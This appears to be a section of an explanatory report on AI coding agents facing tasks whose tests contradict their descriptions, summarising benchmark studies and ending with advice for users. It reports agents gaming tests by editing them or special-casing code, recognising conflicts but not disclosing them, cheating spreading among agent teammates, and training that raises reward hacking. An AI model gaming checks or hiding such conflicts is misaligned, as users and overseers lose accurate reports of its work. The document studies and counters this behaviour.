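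A ranking also doesn't determine whether the agent should tell anyone about the conflict. An agent that follows the shop's policy over a customer's request has respected the ranking, but the customer may never learn that the agent dropped the request.

Models don't reliably follow rankings of instructions either. In WhoWins, a policy placed first in the system message lost most of its conflicts with later lines in every Qwen model, but won most of them in gpt-oss, a family that OpenAI trained to follow such a hierarchy. When the prompt gave each instruction a priority number, no model reached 95% reliability, even with only two priority levels.

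Zhang, Li and colleagues tested frontier models such as GPT-5.4 on tasks with up to 12 levels, and the models passed only about 40% of them. The models are better at resolving single conflicts than this score suggests, because a task counts as passed only if the model satisfies every instruction that should prevail. For example, a model that satisfies each of these instructions 86% of the time, independently, would pass about 40% of tasks that have six of them.

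### Coding tasks that contradict their tests

Gaming of checks is easiest to measure in programming, where the check is a set of tests. Zhong and colleagues built ImpossibleBench by having Claude Sonnet 4 alter the tests of existing coding tasks in two ways. A one-off change replaces a single expected result, so that a test requires 5 where the description implies 4. A conflicting change keeps the original test and adds another that requires a different result for the same input, so the tests also contradict each other.

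SWE-bench tasks involve repairing real projects. For these, Zhong and colleagues ran the altered tests on the known correct repair and on the unrepaired code, and discarded a task if either passed. This left 349 tasks of each type. Another 103 of each type came from LiveCodeBench, for which they had no standard solutions to run.

Zhong and colleagues call any pass on these tasks cheating, because an agent can pass only by departing from the description. Some agents edited the tests, although their instructions forbade it. Others wrote code that handled the tested case differently from all similar cases.

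GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off tasks from SWE-bench but only 2.9% of those from LiveCodeBench. A LiveCodeBench task asks for one function and describes it in full, and the agent had no tools in the main experiment. In SWE-bench, the agent works on a large project with tools for running commands and editing files, and the task description is a bug report that may barely mention the detail under test. Difficulty doesn't seem to explain the gap, since agents cheated more on the impossible versions of easy SWE-bench tasks than on those of hard ones.

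### Did the agent notice?

An agent that passes an impossible task may have missed the contradiction, or it may have noticed and said nothing. Zhong and colleagues found some evidence about which by trying four prompts on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. The loosest told the agent to follow the description, pass all tests and leave the test file alone. The strictest told it to examine the tests critically, and to stop and explain if any were flawed. Changing the prompt cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% of tasks to 1%, but o3 still cheated on 33% under the strictest prompt. The prompts did not significantly affect performance on the original tasks.

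GPT-5 could therefore avoid cheating on nearly all these tasks. This doesn't prove that it had detected the contradictions under the looser prompts, because the strictest prompt also told it to look for them.

Giving agents a way to flag the task provides better evidence of whether they notice a contradiction. In the SWE-bench experiments, the prompt already told agents to look for flawed tests and stop if they found any, but they had no way to stop, because the set-up returned the test results after each failed attempt and let them try again. Zhong and colleagues then let agents end the run and call for a human by submitting a set phrase. On the conflicting tasks, GPT-5's cheating fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. In most of the cases where the option prevented cheating, the agent could probably already tell that something was wrong but couldn't stop, although the option also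 served as another reminder to look for flawed tests. Claude Opus 4.1's rate fell much less, so being unable to stop doesn't explain most of its cheating.

In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) looked for more direct evidence in the agents' written reasoning. They wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the description. In one task, the agent had to write a palindrome checker that ignores punctuation, but one test required the function to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". Seven models attempted each task six times under varying conditions, such as a history of failure or a warning that a human would review every change.

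The last two columns of the table cover only the runs in which the agent cheated. Two other models labeled the reasoning and the final reports, and a label counted only if both models assigned it.

| Model | Cheated (of 120 runs) | Explained the conflict clearly | Recognised it but did not disclose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 23 | 13 |
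| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 30 | 16 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 70 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 19 | 32 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0 | 98 |

In 97% of the 467 runs with cheating, the agent recognised the conflict in its reasoning, but only 30% of the final reports explained it clearly. Many of the others disclosed it only partly. In one task, a faulty test required 100°C to equal 210°F, and GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its program preserved the tests' "calibration expectation". A user would have to know that 100°C is 212°F to see the problem. The two Claude models told the user about the faulty test in 238 of their 240 runs.

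Kimi K3 cheated as often as Qwen3.7-Plus, but each time it disclosed the conflict at least partly, and it often asked for the test to be corrected. This is close to announcing its choice and far less harmful than what Gemini 3.6 Flash did, but a benchmark that counts only passes would not show this difference.

These tasks are so small that the contradiction is hard to overlook. Agents probably miss contradictions more often in large projects. When Biyani and Dvijotham asked GPT-5.6 Sol directly whether SWE-bench tasks contradicted their altered tests, it missed 39.8% of the conflicts. Some of the passes on ImpossibleBench's SWE-bench tasks must therefore come from agents that didn't notice the contradiction.

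### When following the test is reasonable

An agent may also see the disagreement and conclude in good faith that the test is right. Tests are often newer than the description, because developers update them when they change their minds about what a program should do. Dan and colleagues corrected the instruction rather than the tests in 10 of the 15 contradictions they found.

Zhong and colleagues describe a case where the agent seems to have reasoned this way. The task was to stop a database tool from relying on outdated option names, but the altered test required the outdated name to take precedence when both were present. Claude Opus 4.1 followed the test and explained that the tool should remain compatible with older programs. Claude Opus 4, which was monitoring for cheating, accepted the explanation. Zhong and colleagues say it is unclear whether the agent made up an excuse or misunderstood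 the task.

In other cases, following the test doesn't contradict the description. Biyani and Dvijotham found that in 51 of their 349 altered SWE-bench tasks, the changed assertion was unrelated to the description. If the same share applies to ImpossibleBench's one-off tasks, such tasks would account for at most 15 of GPT-5's 76 percentage points.

None of these explanations works for the conflicting tasks, where the tests require two different results for the same input. No consistent intention, newer or older, could explain such tests, yet GPT-5 still passed 54% of them. Even when an agent believes in good faith that a test reflects a newer decision, that doesn't justify silence, because the agent can follow the test and add a sentence saying so.

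### What makes agents cheat more or less

The prompt also affects how newer models behave. Ozer and Nti originally asked for a program that follows the description, but also said that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. They then told all seven models that the description takes priority if a test contradicts it, and that the agent should leave that test failing and explain why. No model cheated in any of the 280 runs with this addition, and in 279 the agent reported the conflict. In matching runs without it, the five models that had cheated did so 88% of the time.

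Ozer and Nti attribute this to one sentence that states the priority. But the added text also included an instruction to report the conflict and an assurance that reporting it was acceptable. The experiment can't show which of these parts was necessary.

The statement about acceptance may have caused much of the cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested it separately by giving GPT-5.6 Luna agents programming problems with one faulty test. When the instructions said that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 when that sentence was left out. The instructions forbade cheating in both cases, so the statement led many agents to break an explicit rule.

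Vaid also let agents see the work of supposed teammates. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. One agent's silent choice to cheat could therefore spread through a team, though a warning from an honest teammate reduced the spread.

The wording of the prompt also affects whether an agent that stops tells anyone why. In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) gave three models seven SWE-bench repairs with conflicting tests and told them that the tests couldn't be satisfied. When the prompt left open how to end the task, Claude Fable 5.1 referred the matter to a human in all 13 runs that included no further hints. When a prompt derived from ImpossibleBench told it to stop if it found flawed tests, it just stopped in all seven runs. The samples are small, but the model seems to have taken the word "stop"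 literally.

In Zhang's experiment, agents edited the protected tests in only 3 of 202 runs, each time after a message that falsely claimed to give permission. Zhang counted only edits to the tests, so this low rate doesn't show that the agents cheated less than those in Ozer and Nti's study. In that study, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 103 runs, each time by changing its own program rather than the tests.

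Developers now report such tests for their own models. *Reward Hacking* summarizes the results from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. On impossible coding problems, the model cheated in 37.5% of cases without special instructions and 20.0% when a prompt discouraged it. The rates for the older Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%. On impossible tasks in a computer's graphical interface, the prompt cut Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6 cheated more often with the prompt (31.6%) than without it (24.0%). The later Claude 5.5 models never cheated in Ozer and Nti's study, but that study used different tasks, so the comparison doesn't show how much the models improved.

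Training can increase cheating as well as reduce it. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b on coding tasks whose grading it could exploit, and its rate of cheating on ImpossibleBench's LiveCodeBench tasks rose from 3% to 38%. Versions first trained to follow a set of principles, including never to game an evaluation, also learned to cheat when trained on the same coding tasks. Undetected contradictions in a developer's training tasks could teach agents to cheat by accident, because an agent that games the tests earns more reward than one that reports the problem.

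### What a user can do

A user can start by stating which source the agent should follow if two conflict. For a coding task, the user could write, "If the bug report and the tests disagree, follow the bug report, leave the test failing and tell me." Asking the agent to report the conflict is at least as important as setting the priority, because the user may have picked the wrong source and can correct that only if the agent reports the conflict.

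Ranking sources doesn't help when the instructions all come from one person, who may not know that they conflict. It is better to ask the model to look for contradictions as a separate step before the work begins. Models recognise far more conflicts when asked than they mention unprompted, but asking also causes false alarms. He and colleagues added a prompt that told models to check for conflicts and ask about any they found. GPT-4o then asked for clarification on 96% of the instructions with one conflict, up from 1%, but also on 40% of the sound ones. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the figures with the added prompt were 84% and 22%.

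If 50 of 1,000 instructions contained a conflict, GPT-4o would ask about 48 of them and about 380 of the 950 sound ones, or about eight needless questions for each useful one. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models should do better. When asked only for a verdict, DeepSeek-R1 raised about 8 false alarms per 100 sound instructions, which would mean about 76 needless questions here. If the agent quotes the conflicting sentences, the user can dismiss a false alarm quickly.

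The agent also needs permission to stop and a way to report the conflict. A user can say that explaining a conflict counts as finishing the task, and should avoid saying that the work is accepted as soon as the tests pass. "Stop and tell me why" is a safer instruction than "stop". The developer can add a way to end the run with a message, as Zhong and colleagues did, and ensure that an agent working through tool calls can also send text to the user.

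Instructions like these reduce gaming but don't make it impossible, so the agent's own report shouldn't be the only evidence. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests cut successful cheating to almost zero, but agents also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks. Giving agents read-only access to the tests preserved their performance, though they could still write code that singled out the tested cases. A user who can't hide all the tests can hold a few back and run them at the end. If a program passes every visible test but fails a hidden one on a similar input, its code is worth inspecting.
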